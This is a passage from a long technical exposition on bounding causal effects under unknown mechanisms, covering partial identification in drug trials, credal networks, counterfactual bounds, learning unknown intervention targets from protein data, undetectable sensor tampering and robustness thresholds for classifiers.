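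A more basic problem is that the 60% bound is valid only if the arrow from therapy to spread is causal, but the builders of the network tested the network as a predictor. It is meant to predict, before surgery, whether the cancer has already spread, while adjuvant therapy usually comes after surgery. The arrow may therefore exist because doctors give more therapy to patients whose cancer has spread. In that case, changing the policy would leave the rate of spread at 9%, and the 60% would be something like the rate among the patients who now receive the most therapy.

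Hospitals differ in how often they give chemotherapy to a given type of patient, but none assigns it arbitrarily. Intervals covering the range of actual practice would make the therapy part of the analysis more realistic, and Wijk and colleagues' later algorithm could use them directly.

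## A drug study in which an unknown process chose who was treated

If doctors give more therapy to sicker patients, hospital records mix the effect of the therapy with the doctors' reasons for prescribing it. The unknown process determined who was treated before anyone analysed the data, and its choices may have depended on facts about the patients that nobody recorded.

Here is an invented study of a drug. Each cell shows a share of all patients.

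| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 40% | 10% |
| Did not take it | 20% | 30% |

A hospital wants to know how many patients would recover if all of them took the drug. In the network, a hidden variable U has arrows to both the drug and recovery, and the drug has an arrow to recovery. Giving everyone the drug changes nothing for the half who took it anyway, so they contribute the same 40% as before. The records show nothing about how the other half would respond to it. If q is the share of that half who would recover with the drug, then

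P(recovery if everyone takes the drug) = 0.4 + 0.5q,

which lies between 0.4 and 0.9. Had a coin toss decided who took the drug, the two halves would be alike, q would be 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the answer would be 0.8 too. An ordinary query for the probability of recovery given the drug returns 0.8 whoever made the choice.

By the same reasoning, between 20% and 70% would recover if nobody took the drug, so its effect on the recovery rate lies between −0.3 and 0.7. Robins (1989) and Manski (1990) derived these bounds independently. The interval always has width 1 and contains zero (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014, *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*), so without further assumptions we cannot tell from such records whether a drug helps.

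An assumption about how treatment was chosen can settle whether a drug helps. Richardson and colleagues use a hypothetical study of 2,000 HIV patients, of whom 1,400 chose to take the drug AZT and 600 did not. In each group 500 died, so the death rate is 48 percentage points lower among those who took AZT. Without further assumptions, AZT's effect on the death rate could be anywhere from a 70-point reduction to a 30-point increase. If the patients who chose AZT were sicker, meaning at least as likely to die as the others with or without the drug, then AZT lowers the death rate by at least 48 points. If they were healthier, the effect is between a 48-point reduction and a 30-point increase, so the drug may be harmful. The conclusion depends on an assumption about why patients chose AZT, which can't be tested with these records.

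### Response types and trials with imperfect compliance

The hidden variable U could represent many things, such as genes, income or a doctor's hunch. But when the drug and the outcome each have two values, a patient can respond in only four ways: recover with or without the drug, recover only with it ("helped"), recover only without it ("harmed"), or not recover either way. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013; first presented in 1994) treats these response types as the values of U. Grouping U's original values this way loses nothing relevant to the question, whatever U represents.

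They apply this to randomised trials in which some people ignore their assignment. Patients then also differ in compliance: some always take the drug, some never do, some do as they are told, and some do the opposite. Four compliance types and four response types make sixteen combinations, whose unknown shares q(c, r) add up to one. Each observed frequency is a sum of some of these shares. For example,

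P(takes drug and recovers | assigned to control) = Σ q(c, r),

where c is "always takes it" or "does the opposite", and r is "recovers either way" or "helped". The effect of the drug is the total share of helped patients minus the total share of harmed ones. Finding its minimum and maximum is a linear programme, that is, the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, and standard software solves it exactly.

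The programme assumes that assignment is random, that it affects recovery only through the drug actually taken, and that a patient responds to the drug in the same way whether they chose it or had it imposed on them.

One of Balke and Pearl's artificial data sets shows how much the programme can extract.

| | Assigned to control | Assigned to drug |
|---|---|---|
| No drug, did not recover | 0.32 | 0.02 |
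| Drug, did not recover | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| No drug, recovered | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Drug, recovered | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Patients assigned to the drug recover far more often (81% against 36%), but fewer of them take it (31% against 64%). Applying the simple bounds to each arm and combining the results puts the drug's effect between −0.36 and 0.01, which doesn't show whether it helps or harms. The linear programme gives a range of −0.23 to −0.15, so the drug is harmful.

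One can check the −0.15 by counting. When assigned to the drug, 67% of patients don't take it and recover. Randomisation means the control arm represents the same population, and only 36% of that arm recover, so at least 31% of the population are in the first group but fail to recover when assigned to control. These people recover without the drug, so they must take it when assigned to control. Another 17% take the drug when assigned to it and fail to recover. The two groups do not overlap, so if everyone takes the drug, at least 48% fail to recover and at most 52% recover. If nobody takes it, at least 67% recover, so the drug's average effect on recovery is at most −0.15.

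The argument works because it follows the same type of patient through both arms. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) reports that Balke and Pearl's programme also showed that Robins's earlier bounds for such trials were wider than necessary.

### The cholestyramine trial

Balke and Pearl's method also gives informative bounds on real data. A long American trial compared cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, with a placebo. For 337 of the trial's subjects, with non-compliance of 38.8%, Richardson and colleagues report that the drug raises the probability of a good response by between 0.392 and 0.780.

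The width of this interval, 0.388, equals the rate of non-compliance, as expected if patients on placebo could not get the drug. In that case, the placebo arm directly shows what happens without the drug, and the only unknown is how the non-compliers in the drug arm would have responded to it.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that side effects could make people on the drug skip more doses than people on the placebo. This would undermine an analysis that matches patients across the arms by how much of their dose they took. The bounds don't depend on this matching.

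The figures depend on treating each person as either taking the drug or not, but the data record the proportion of the dose that each person took. If somebody who took a third of the dose counts as a non-complier but still benefited from it, assignment has influenced the outcome in a way that the model rules out. The figures also ignore sampling error. With 337 subjects split about evenly, the standard error of a share near one half in each group is almost four percentage points, so the lower end is less certain than three decimal places suggest, though it is far from zero.

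### Causal models as credal networks

Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas (2020), in *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks*, extend this reasoning to larger networks. In a structural causal model, each observed variable has an equation that computes its value from its observed parents and a hidden variable, so all the randomness is in the hidden variables. The model can be read as a Bayesian network in which the hidden variables have no parents and the observed variables' probability tables contain only zeros and ones.

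Suppose the equations are known but the distributions of the hidden variables are not. The data constrain those distributions, because the probabilities of all the hidden values that produce an observation must add up to that observation's frequency. For example, suppose a hidden variable has three values, the first of which makes X equal 0 while the other two make it equal 1. If X is 0 in a third of all cases, the first hidden value has probability 1/3, and the other two share the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion.

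The distributions that satisfy such equations form a credal set, and putting these sets in the hidden variables' tables produces a credal network. Zaffalon and colleagues prove that this network contains exactly the versions of the model that reproduce the data. The proof covers models in which each observed variable has only one hidden parent, although one hidden variable may influence several observed ones. The lowest and highest answers from the network are therefore the exact bounds, and they are equal if the data determine the answer. An intervention is modeled by replacing an equation with a constant before running the query.

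The drug study fits this description. Its hidden variable has eight values, one for each combination of response type and whether the person took the drug. The table of results gives four equations. In one, the people who recovered without the drug, 20% of the total, are either "recovers either way" or "harmed". In another, the 30% who took no drug and did not recover are either "helped" or "recovers neither way". If everyone took the drug, the first group would add between 0 and 20 points to the recovery rate and the second between 0 and 30, so the rate would again be between 0.4 and 0.9.

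An analyst who doesn't know the equations can give the hidden variable one value for each possible function from parents to outcome, as with the response types. The number of functions grows very fast with the number of parents. A yes-or-no variable with four yes-or-no parents needs 2¹⁶, or 65,536, hidden values.

The translation is exact, but larger networks still need an approximate algorithm such as ApproxLP, which computes inner bounds. In tests by Zaffalon and colleagues, ApproxLP handled up to 141 observed variables in trees and 38 in more densely connected graphs within a minute.

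### Why past choices narrow the set and future tampering does not

In the earlier cases, a mechanism open to tampering had a vacuous credal set. In the drug study, a vacuous set for the hidden variable would allow any recovery rate from 0 to 1. But the unknown process helped produce the study's records, so any theory about what it saw and how it chose must reproduce the four observed shares. This narrows the recovery rate to between 0.4 and 0.9. A process that will act next year has left no records, so past data are compatible with anything it might do.

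The two kinds of ignorance can occur together. Suppose the hospital keeps what it has learnt about its patients, but an unknown process will decide who gets the drug from now on. If this process cannot see patients' response types, it can only choose what share of them to treat, and the recovery rate will be between 0.2 and 0.9. If it can see the types, the range is again 0 to 1. Given the records, it is possible that everyone who recovered did so only because of the choice made for them, in which case nobody would recover if every choice were reversed.

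Data on more patients of the same kind would let us estimate the numbers 0.4 and 0.9 more precisely, but would not bring them closer together. A randomised trial would narrow the gap because it adds new equations. Evidence about the process would also narrow it, for example evidence that doctors never withheld the drug from anyone it was sure to help.

These bounds treat the observed frequencies as exact, which a finite sample never guarantees. Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*, warn that bounds can miss the truth when the true equations are unknown. In their example, the records of 700 patients imply that a treatment helped at most 1.5% of them, but the same records could have come from a model in which it helps 15%. This is possible but extremely unlikely, because 47% of treated women recover in that model, and only one of 110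 did in the records. The warning still holds for small samples, where a guarantee needs a margin around each observed frequency.

### Expectation maximisation and its inner bounds

The 2023 paper proves that computing the effect of an intervention is NP-hard even when the graph is a polytree. Zaffalon and colleagues therefore offer an approximate method that works for any acyclic model with discrete variables:

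1. Choose a random distribution for the hidden variables.
2. For each patient, compute how probable each hidden value is, given that patient's record.
3. Average these probabilities over all patients, and use the result as the new distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood of the data stops rising, and discard the run if it stops short of the highest value the data allow.
5. Compute the answer to the query in the resulting model.
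6. Start again from another random distribution, and report the lowest and highest answers over all runs.

Steps 2 and 3 are the standard expectation-maximisation algorithm. Each accepted run ends at a model that reproduces the data, so its answer is possible. The reported range is therefore an inner bound and may miss the true worst case.

This happens easily in the drug study. A random start splits the untreated people who recovered between "recovers either way" and "harmed", and the untreated people who did not recover between "helped" and "recovers neither way". Nothing in the records can change either split, so each run ends with the splits it started with. If the starting distributions are drawn uniformly, only one run in 48 gives a recovery rate below 45%, so there is a two-in-three chance that none of 20 runs does. In that case, a hospital that requires at least 45% recovery in the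 worst case would approve the policy, although the true worst case is 40%.

Zaffalon and colleagues attach a probability to the error. Let L be the width of the range found after k runs. If the answers are spread evenly over the true range, the probability that neither true end lies more than εL outside the range found is approximately

1 − 2(1 + ε)^(2−k) + (1 + 2ε)^(2−k).

For ε = 0.1, this is about 68% after 20 runs and 98% after 50. If all k runs return the same number, the probability that the query has a single answer is 1 + 9/3ᵏ − 8/2ᵏ, which is 98.5% for nine runs.

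The assumption of an even spread matters a lot. In the drug study the answers bunch in the middle, and 50 runs get that close to both ends only about one time in four. The general version of the formula fits a beta distribution, which can have thinner tails, and should do better. But it still infers the ends of the range from runs that may never have come near them. An insurer can accept such a credible interval, but it can't replace a worst-case guarantee, especially against an adversary who looks for the extreme settings that random starts miss.

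The method does well on models small enough to check. In the chest-complaint network from the discussion of missing readings, the exact bounds on the probability that smoking is both necessary and sufficient for breathlessness are 0.23 and 0.53, and 71 runs gave 0.24 to 0.51. Across 101 synthetic models, fewer than 200 runs usually brought the error below a tenth of the width of the true range. But for the larger models, the "true" range came from the same method with more than 300 runs and the formula's correction, so those tests are only partly independent.

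Zaffalon and colleagues then apply the method to end-of-life care. Most terminally ill cancer patients want to die at home, but most die in institutions. They estimate the share of patients who would die at home with help from Triangolo, a home-assistance association, but in hospital without it. After 160 runs, the estimate was 30% to 31%, compared with 3% to 10% for making patients aware that death is near. They conclude that offering Triangolo to everyone should reduce hospital deaths by 30%. That overstates the gain, because the figure compares helping everyone with helping nobody, and some patients already receive this help.

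The true range may also be wider than this narrow interval. The hidden variable for place of death has 65,536 values, while none in the synthetic tests had more than 256. When an answer is the sum of thousands of randomly drawn shares, their variations tend to cancel, so the runs can agree closely even if the true range is wide.

### What would have happened otherwise

If a question is about one particular case, an unknown mechanism leaves a range of possible answers even when nothing confounds the data. Balke and Pearl imagine a party that Bob attends 90% of the time if Ann does and 10% of the time if she does not. Tonight neither is there, and they ask how likely Bob would have been to come if Ann had. If only illness or work keeps him from parties Ann attends, the answer is 90%. If he does what Ann does unless he is angry with her, and then does the opposite, his absence tonight means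 he isn't angry, and the answer is 100%. Across all mechanisms that fit the attendance rates, the answer ranges from 8/9 (about 89%) to 100%.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, ask such questions about sequences of decisions. In a Markov decision process, an agent takes an action in some state, and the two together set the probabilities of the next state. Having watched one sequence, say a patient's treatment for sepsis, one asks how other actions would have turned out. A linear programme over response types is hopeless here, because even ten states and two actions need 10²⁰ types. Lally and colleagues prove that it has a solution in closed form. Let o be the probability of what did happen, and p the probability of another outcome under another action. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome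 lies between

max(0, (p − (1 − o)) / o) and min(1, p / o).

With o = p = 0.9, this gives Bob's 8/9 to 1.

Wide intervals compound over many steps, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. The more intuitive one is that an observed outcome cannot become less likely in the imagined case, and an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot become more likely. In one toy example, the assumptions reduce the interval [0, 1] to a single number. They have much less effect on the benchmarks, where the average width falls from 0.646 to 0.552 in the most uncertain environment and from 0.140 to 0.138 in a simulation of sepsis treatment.

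They then compute the policy with the best worst-case reward over all the remaining models. In the sepsis simulation, its average worst-case value was 1,660, compared with −85 for a policy based on the Gumbel-max model, which is popular and assumes one particular mechanism. A policy that optimises the worst case should win this comparison, so the size of the gap is more informative than its direction. Building the model was also 4 to 251 times faster.

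The method assumes known transition probabilities and no hidden confounders. If doctors chose sepsis treatments for reasons missing from the records, probabilities estimated from those records would be wrong, and so would the intervals computed from them.

### Using part of a causal diagram

From the records alone, the share of patients the drug helped could be anywhere from 0% to 70%. Suppose a randomised trial on the same population finds that 70% recover with the drug and 40% without it. The formulas of Tian and Pearl (2000), which combine the records and the trial, narrow the range to between 30% and 60%.

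Further variables can narrow the bounds again, even without a complete causal diagram. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, add constraints for covariates that the treatment does not influence, such as age or sex. The data on each covariate may come from a separate source, with no record of how the covariates vary together. In simulations with six covariates, the average width fell from 0.3965 under Tian and Pearl's formulas to 0.3165. A simpler method that uses only the most informative covariate for each bound achieved most of that reduction, with an average width of 0.3247.

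Xie and Li also use mediators, variables through which the treatment affects the outcome. With one confounder and one mediator, the average interval width fell from 0.2833 to 0.2308. A mediator adds independences that are equations between products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer a linear programme. Xie and Li acknowledge that a solver may stop at a local optimum, in which case the interval is again only an inner bound.

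## Protein measurements with unknown intervention targets

In the drug study, the analyst knew which variable the unknown process had set. Laboratory biologists, by contrast, often know when they intervened, because they added the chemical themselves, but don't know everything it changed. By comparing treated and untreated cells, they can try to infer which variables belong in W, the set that the modeller has so far had to name in advance.

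The standard test data come from Sachs and colleagues, who in 2005 measured eleven signalling molecules, mostly proteins, in individual human immune cells. They ran nine experiments, most of them with a chemical that activates or inhibits one molecule. They inferred a network of 17 arrows by assuming that each chemical acted only on its intended target, though a chemical meant for one protein may also affect others. According to *Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data*, published biology supports all 17 arrows, and the network misses three known ones.

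### A node for each chemical

Eaton and Murphy (2007), in *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions*, dropped the assumption that the targets are known. They added a node to the network for each chemical, with the value 1 for cells that received it and 0 for the rest. Arrows may run from a chemical to any number of proteins, but not into a chemical. A protein with an arrow from one chemical has two tables, one for treated cells and one for untreated cells, while a protein with no arrow from a chemical has one table for all cells. A chemical's targets are the proteins its arrows point to, so they are learned along with the rest of the graph.

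To decide whether a protein needs a second table, they compare how probable the data are with and without it, averaging over the possible table entries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a protein has no other parents and is either high or low, and that every probability of "high" is equally likely beforehand. The probability of a particular sequence of n cells, k of them high, is then

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

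If a protein is high in 8 of 10 untreated cells and 2 of 10 treated cells, separate probability tables for the two groups make the data 15.8 times as probable as a shared table does. If it is high in 8 of 10 cells in each group, the shared table makes the data 2.4 times as probable as separate tables do, so the method doesn't add targets without evidence.

Proteins downstream of a target also change, but their probabilities given their parents stay the same, so the graph needs no arrow from the chemical to them. Telling targets from downstream proteins therefore depends on the graph, which is also unknown. Eaton and Murphy compute the posterior probability of each arrow by adding up the posterior probabilities of all graphs that contain it. Even five variables allow 29,281 acyclic graphs, but an algorithm by Koivisto and Sood computes the sum without listing them and is practical for up to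 about 20 variables. For the eleven proteins and six chemicals, the computation took about half an hour on a laptop, with at most two parents per node.

### Side effects on neighbouring proteins

Eaton and Murphy used 5,400 cells, 600 from each experiment, and classed each measurement as low, medium or high. They counted arrows with a posterior probability above one half and recovered the intended target of five of the six chemicals. For the sixth chemical, G06976, they missed the intended target PKC and found five other proteins. The chemicals had multiple targets, typically a protein and some of its immediate neighbours. For example, a chemical that inhibits PIP2 also had an arrow to a neighbour of PIP2.

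Researchers disagree about whether these side effects are real. In *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*, a longer draft, Eaton and Murphy tested the models on held-out cells. The model with learned targets predicted these cells best, beating even a model that kept the intended targets but let the chemicals change those targets' tables in any way. However, the learned-target model's arrows between proteins matched the accepted network less well, scoring 0.714 against 0.816 for the model that used the intended targets (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The accepted network is itself doubtful, because it leaves out unmeasured molecules and shows a two-way link between PIP2 and PIP3 as a one-way arrow.

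Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019), in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*, suggest instead that there may be no off-target effects, because their algorithm for unknown targets recovered the network from these data about as well as an earlier one that takes the targets as given. This evidence is indirect, since they compared arrows between proteins and used the same doubtful network as the standard. A later reanalysis, *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026), finds that the mechanism of the protein Erk shifts under G06976, which is one of the side effects that Eaton and Murphy reported.

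Feedback could explain why neighbours seem to change together. *RECLAIM* (2026) allows cycles and recovers one between the proteins Raf and Mek, in line with known biology. If an acyclic graph has only the arrow from Raf to Mek, a chemical that acts on Mek alone will appear to act on Raf too. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* lists cycles, unmeasured confounders and uncertainty about how specific the chemicals are among its reasons for doubting this benchmark.

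If a protein's table changes under treatment, the protein belongs in W, whether the chemical acted on it directly or through something unmeasured. That distinction matters more to a biologist looking for a drug's target than to someone choosing W.

The longer draft also applies the method to 271 genes from 327 leukaemia patients, treating each of seven disease subtypes as an unknown intervention. The responsible gene ranked first in the two subtypes with a known genetic cause. With this many variables, Eaton and Murphy had to use a local search, which may miss the best graph.

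### When the targets are identifiable

Squires and colleagues proved that their algorithm, UT-IGSP, finds the correct targets given enough data. It searches for the graph with the lowest score, which is the number of arrows plus the number of variables in each experiment whose distribution given their parents differs from the untreated data. Suppose X influences Y and a chemical changes only X. With the arrow from X to Y, the score is 2, for one arrow and one changed distribution. With the arrow reversed, both the distribution of Y and that of X given Y will generally change, so the score is 3. Counting targets therefore also helps to find the direction of the arrow.

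As the sample size grows without limit, UT-IGSP recovers every intervention target, and it recovers the graph up to alternatives that the experiments cannot distinguish. The proof assumes no hidden common causes and requires some data without interventions. It also requires a faithfulness assumption, which implies that intervening on a variable changes its distribution, both on its own and conditional on any set of other variables.

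Squires and colleagues use a two-variable example to show why they need this last assumption. X has variance 1, and Y equals X plus noise of variance 1, so Y has variance 2. An intervention on Y halves the effect of X and raises the noise variance to 1.75, which leaves the variance of Y at 2. The same data would arise if Y influenced X and the intervention had changed X. An analyst could therefore detect the change but not tell whether W should contain X or Y.

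### Recent methods and what they assume

UT-IGSP searches greedily, so with limited data it may miss the graph with the best score. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (Xu, Taeb and colleagues, 2026) replaces the greedy search with an exact one. For every variable and every candidate set of parents, the method first works out which experiments most plausibly targeted that variable. A solver then chooses one parent set per variable to get the best total score without creating cycles. It proved its answer optimal in 126 of 180 synthetic tests, compared with 34 for a direct formulation of the same problem. The graph with the best score can still be wrong if the sample is small or the assumptions fail.

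The method relies on strict assumptions that relationships are linear with Gaussian noise, that there are no hidden confounders, and that an intervention cuts a variable off from all its parents. On synthetic data that met these assumptions, it generally identified targets better than UT-IGSP. Xu and colleagues also used 40,000 measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal structure is known because people built it. Without knowing which lamp colour each experiment had changed, they recovered all 23 true arrows and added four false ones. The lowest number of false arrows for UT-IGSP was seven.

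*SCOUT* (Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri, 2026) allows cycles, nonlinear relationships and interventions that leave a variable's parents in place, but still excludes hidden confounders. Its simulations used ten variables, with one experiment per variable and 1,000 samples per experiment.

| What the intervention changed | Accuracy in finding the target (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Mean of the noise | 1.00 |
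| Spread of the noise | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| How the variable responds to its parents | 0.26 to 0.61 |

Random guessing would score about 0.1. Turkoglu and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last row to the small effect that such interventions have on the overall distribution. They prove that an exact optimum finds the targets given unlimited data, but 1,000 samples per experiment were not enough. A careful saboteur would choose this kind of intervention, a change in how a variable responds to its parents, because it may hardly move the variable's own average.

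All these methods assume that an intervention adds no new parents, which rules out structural interventions. *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions* (Mascaro and Castelletti, 2023) drops that assumption and computes a posterior over graphs, targets and the targets' new parents. The answer may then be a class of equivalent explanations rather than a single one. For problems with thousands of genes, *Identifying biological perturbation targets through causal differential networks* (Wu, Padia and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on examples to predict the targets. The model outperformed the alternatives on seven single-cell datasets, but good average accuracy does not guarantee that it has found every target.

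### Choosing W from evidence

Evidence about targets can justify a smaller W and so a narrower bound. In the insurance example, the upper bound on false negatives was 13.9% if customers could change all three variables and 7.2% if they could change only their driving history. If the insurer tested its new premiums in one region and found that only the table for driving history had changed, it would have a reason to use the lower figure elsewhere.

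A bound is invalid if W omits a variable that the process changes, yet most of these methods are designed to avoid selecting too many targets. Xu and colleagues and Turkoglu and colleagues penalise every additional target. In simulations, Squires and colleagues reported a change only if it was significant at the 1 in 100,000 level. Eaton and Murphy's threshold of one half would exclude a variable with a 40% chance of being a target.

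Choosing W for a guarantee calls for a much lower threshold. Even then, the small risks add up over the omitted variables, as they do over many confidence intervals. An insurer could instead average over the sets of variables that customers might change. If there is a 95% probability that customers change only their driving history and a 5% probability that they change all three variables, the probability of a false negative is at most 0.95 × 7.2% + 0.05 × 13.9%, or about 7.5%. That figure depends on the prior, so it is not a worst-case guarantee.

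Biologists can also estimate the new table from experiments. If they plan to use the same chemical again at the same dose, they can replace the vacuous credal set for each affected protein with intervals around the frequencies seen in treated cells. This is reasonable because the chemical's effect doesn't depend on the analysis, whereas an adversary may adapt to it.

### Tampering that leaves the readings unchanged

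In the two-sensor network, suppose an intruder controls B and can see A but not the fault. He makes B alarm with probability 0.5 when A alarms and about 0.11 when it doesn't. An uncompromised B would alarm at the same rates, so he can learn them by watching the sensors. The four combinations of readings then occur as often as before, but B's reading no longer adds any information about the fault to what A's reading provides.

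| Readings | How often | Probability of a fault, B honest | Probability of a fault, B controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarm | 9% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Only A alarms | 9% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Only B alarms | 9% | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| Neither alarms | 73% | 0.001 | 0.012 |

B's reading now depends only on A's, so it adds no information about the fault. If the operator shuts the machine down when either sensor alarms, she will still do so 27% of the time, but the probability of a missed fault rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. No statistical test on the readings can detect this, however many she collects, because the intruder chose his parameters to leave the distribution of the readings unchanged. Squires and colleagues defend their faithfulness assumption on the grounds that violations have probability zero if the parameters are drawn at random, so their defense does not apply here.

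He needed a structural intervention to do this, because B had to depend on A. A parametric intervention, in which B depends only on the fault, would always show up in enough readings if the other tables are correct. B's alarm rates with and without a fault are two unknowns, and the logs give two equations for them:

- When A alarms, B alarms with probability 0.5 × (rate with a fault) + 0.5 × (rate without).
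- When A is silent, B alarms with probability 0.012 × (rate with a fault) + 0.988 × (rate without).

Only the original rates, 0.9 and 0.1, reproduce the original readings.

Data can reveal an intervention only if the intervention changes the joint distribution of the recorded variables. If that distribution stays the same, the network's inferences about those variables remain correct. The intervention can then cause errors only in inferences about something unrecorded, such as the fault, or about the effect of a further intervention.

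The operator can expose this intruder by having mechanics check for faults directly, because his tampering makes B alarm on only 46% of faulty machines instead of 90%. If the mechanics found ten faulty machines, the chance that B had alarmed on five or fewer would be about 1 in 600 without tampering and 71% with it. The mechanics must choose the machines unpredictably, because an intruder who knows which ones they will open can leave B alone on those.

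Even complete records of past faults do not bound what an adversary will do next. If tampering had the same independent chance of happening each day, 1,000 clean days would show with 95% confidence that the chance is below about 0.3% a day. But an adversary waiting for the right moment would produce the same record. The operator could reasonably rule him out if B were sealed or he had no access to it, but the readings don't show whether either is true. If he can reach B, then B belongs in W however clean its record is. The worst cases computed for the shutdown rules with B in W already cover an adversary who imitates an untampered sensor, so those bounds hold even if the operator doesn't detect him.

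## How large a change one classification survives

An operator who cannot rule out tampering with B may also have no idea how much to expect. The bounds so far require an assumption about the amount, even if the assumption is "any amount". She can avoid making one by working out how much tampering it would take to change her conclusion about the machine she is assessing.

The usual tool for this is the contaminated model. Take a distribution P and let an unknown process replace a share ε of it with any distribution Q:

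P′ = (1 − ε)P + εQ.

At ε = 0, P′ must equal P, and at ε = 1 it can be any distribution. A classifier predicts the most probable class given the features it observes. The contamination threshold of a prediction is the smallest ε at which some possible P′ makes another class at least as probable as the predicted one.

### Two thresholds for one verdict

When A alarms and B is silent, the probability of a fault is 0.1, so the verdict is "no fault". If the contamination affects only B's table, a tamperer who sees the fault can raise that probability to at most 0.1 + 0.9ε, as shown in the earlier discussion of the two sensors. This maximum reaches one half, and the verdict flips, at ε = 4/9, or about 0.444.

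Now let the contamination affect the whole joint distribution. The joint probability of these readings is 0.009 with a fault and 0.081 without one. The most damaging Q puts all its weight on a single combination: a fault, an alarm from A and silence from B. The verdict flips when

(1 − ε) × 0.009 + ε = (1 − ε) × 0.081,

so ε / (1 − ε) = 0.072, and ε = 0.072 / 1.072, or about 0.067. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, prove the general formula. If Δ is the difference between the joint probabilities of the two most likely classes with the observed features, the threshold is Δ / (1 + Δ).

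Any contamination of B's table with weight ε is also a contamination of the whole distribution with weight ε. The difference between 0.444 and 0.067 therefore comes entirely from knowing that the fault rate and sensor A are intact. Someone who controls only B has to wait until a machine is faulty and A has detected the fault, which happens in 9% of cases, while someone who can contaminate the whole distribution can produce faulty machines with exactly these readings. At the lower threshold, doing so would raise the share of faulty machines from 10% to 16%, and the share showing this pair of readings from 9% to 15%. If the operator can rule out changes that large from her records, she has grounds for using a higher threshold.

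The same kind of calculation covers other assumptions about where the change can occur.

| What can be contaminated | Threshold for "no fault" |
|---|---|
| A's table | 0.878 |
| B's table | 0.444 |
| The fault rate | 0.444 |
| All three, each with weight ε | 0.149 |
| The whole joint distribution | 0.067 |

A's threshold is high because A already alarms for 90% of faults, so a contaminator can do little except remove its false alarms. When all three tables can be contaminated, the contaminator can interfere with at least one of them in up to 38% of cases without changing the classification. But the sensors' errors must stay independent given the fault, so the contaminator cannot concentrate all the interference on one combination.

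These figures treat both mistakes as equally bad. If a missed fault is four times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should shut the machine down once the probability of a fault reaches 0.2. Contaminating B's table then changes her decision at ε = 1/9, the same ε at which requiring both alarms stopped being worthwhile. Contaminating the whole distribution changes her decision at about ε = 0.011.

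### Robustness quantification

Detavernier and De Bock use such thresholds to judge which of a classifier's predictions to trust, and call this robustness quantification. Their definition allows any family of sets of distributions that starts with the learned distribution alone and grows with a parameter. A prediction's robustness is the parameter value at which some distribution in the set first stops giving the predicted class as its only answer. De Bock (2025), in *Robustness Quantification*, traces the idea to his 2014 paper with Cassio de Campos and Alessandro Antonucci. The 2014 algorithm checks whether the most probable values of some variables, given all the others, remain the most probable when every table changes at once. This check takes about as long as finding those values.

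This takes surprisingly little computation, given how hard worst-case bounds usually are. That is partly because the classifier observes every feature, so there are no unobserved ones to sum over. In a naive Bayes classifier, the joint probabilities of the predicted class and its rival are products that use different rows of the feature tables. The worst case can therefore lower every feature entry in the first product and raise every one in the second without conflict. Only the class distribution affects both products, and a short formula handles it.

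The other classifier that Detavernier and De Bock (2026) study in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* is the generative forest, a version of a random forest that defines a joint distribution. It averages many decision trees, and each branching point in a tree is a weighted sum. They compute its robustness by working up from the leaves and choosing the least favourable weights at each sum. The result is exact because every sum in a forest has its own weights. In the treatment example, the same procedure gave only an outer bound because one table row appeared at several sums. A forest's weights do not describe causal mechanisms, though, so its threshold is little help in identifying which intervention would flip the prediction.

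### Does a low threshold predict errors?

The 2025 experiments used artificial data with three classes and four features. Detavernier and De Bock trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 cases drawn from a mixture of the test distribution and a random distribution. The random distribution made up 0%, 20% or 40% of the mixture, and they used 100 training sets for each combination of size and percentage. They then sorted 1,000 test predictions by reliability and measured the accuracy of the most reliable ones.

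They compared two thresholds, one for contamination of the whole distribution and one for contamination of every table, with five measures of uncertainty. Two measures use the classifier's own probabilities: the chance that the prediction is wrong, and the entropy, which is highest when the classes are equally likely. The other three combine the results of retraining the classifier on ten resampled training sets.

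With 100 cases and no shift, the thresholds performed about as well as the uncertainty measures. As the data became scarcer and the shift larger, the uncertainty measures got worse, while the thresholds got considerably worse only in the most extreme setting. The thresholds' performance also varied less from one training set to another.

Detavernier and De Bock's explanation is that nobody can estimate how far the new distribution is from the old one without labelled data from the new one, whereas a threshold requires no such estimate. The argument is sound, but the experiment favours the thresholds because its shift mixes in a random distribution over all combinations, which is close to the disturbance that whole-distribution contamination describes. A change in one mechanism might give a different ranking.

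Results on real data without shift were less clear. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) tested naive Bayes classifiers on 14 data sets, including credit applications, breast cancer and solar flares. Detavernier and De Bock discarded the least reliable predictions first and averaged the accuracy of the rest over all rejection rates. Entropy scored higher than the threshold for separate tables on eight data sets and lower on six. It scored higher than the whole-distribution threshold on 11. On a set of heart scans with 22 features, entropy scored 0.946 and the whole-distribution threshold scored 0.574.

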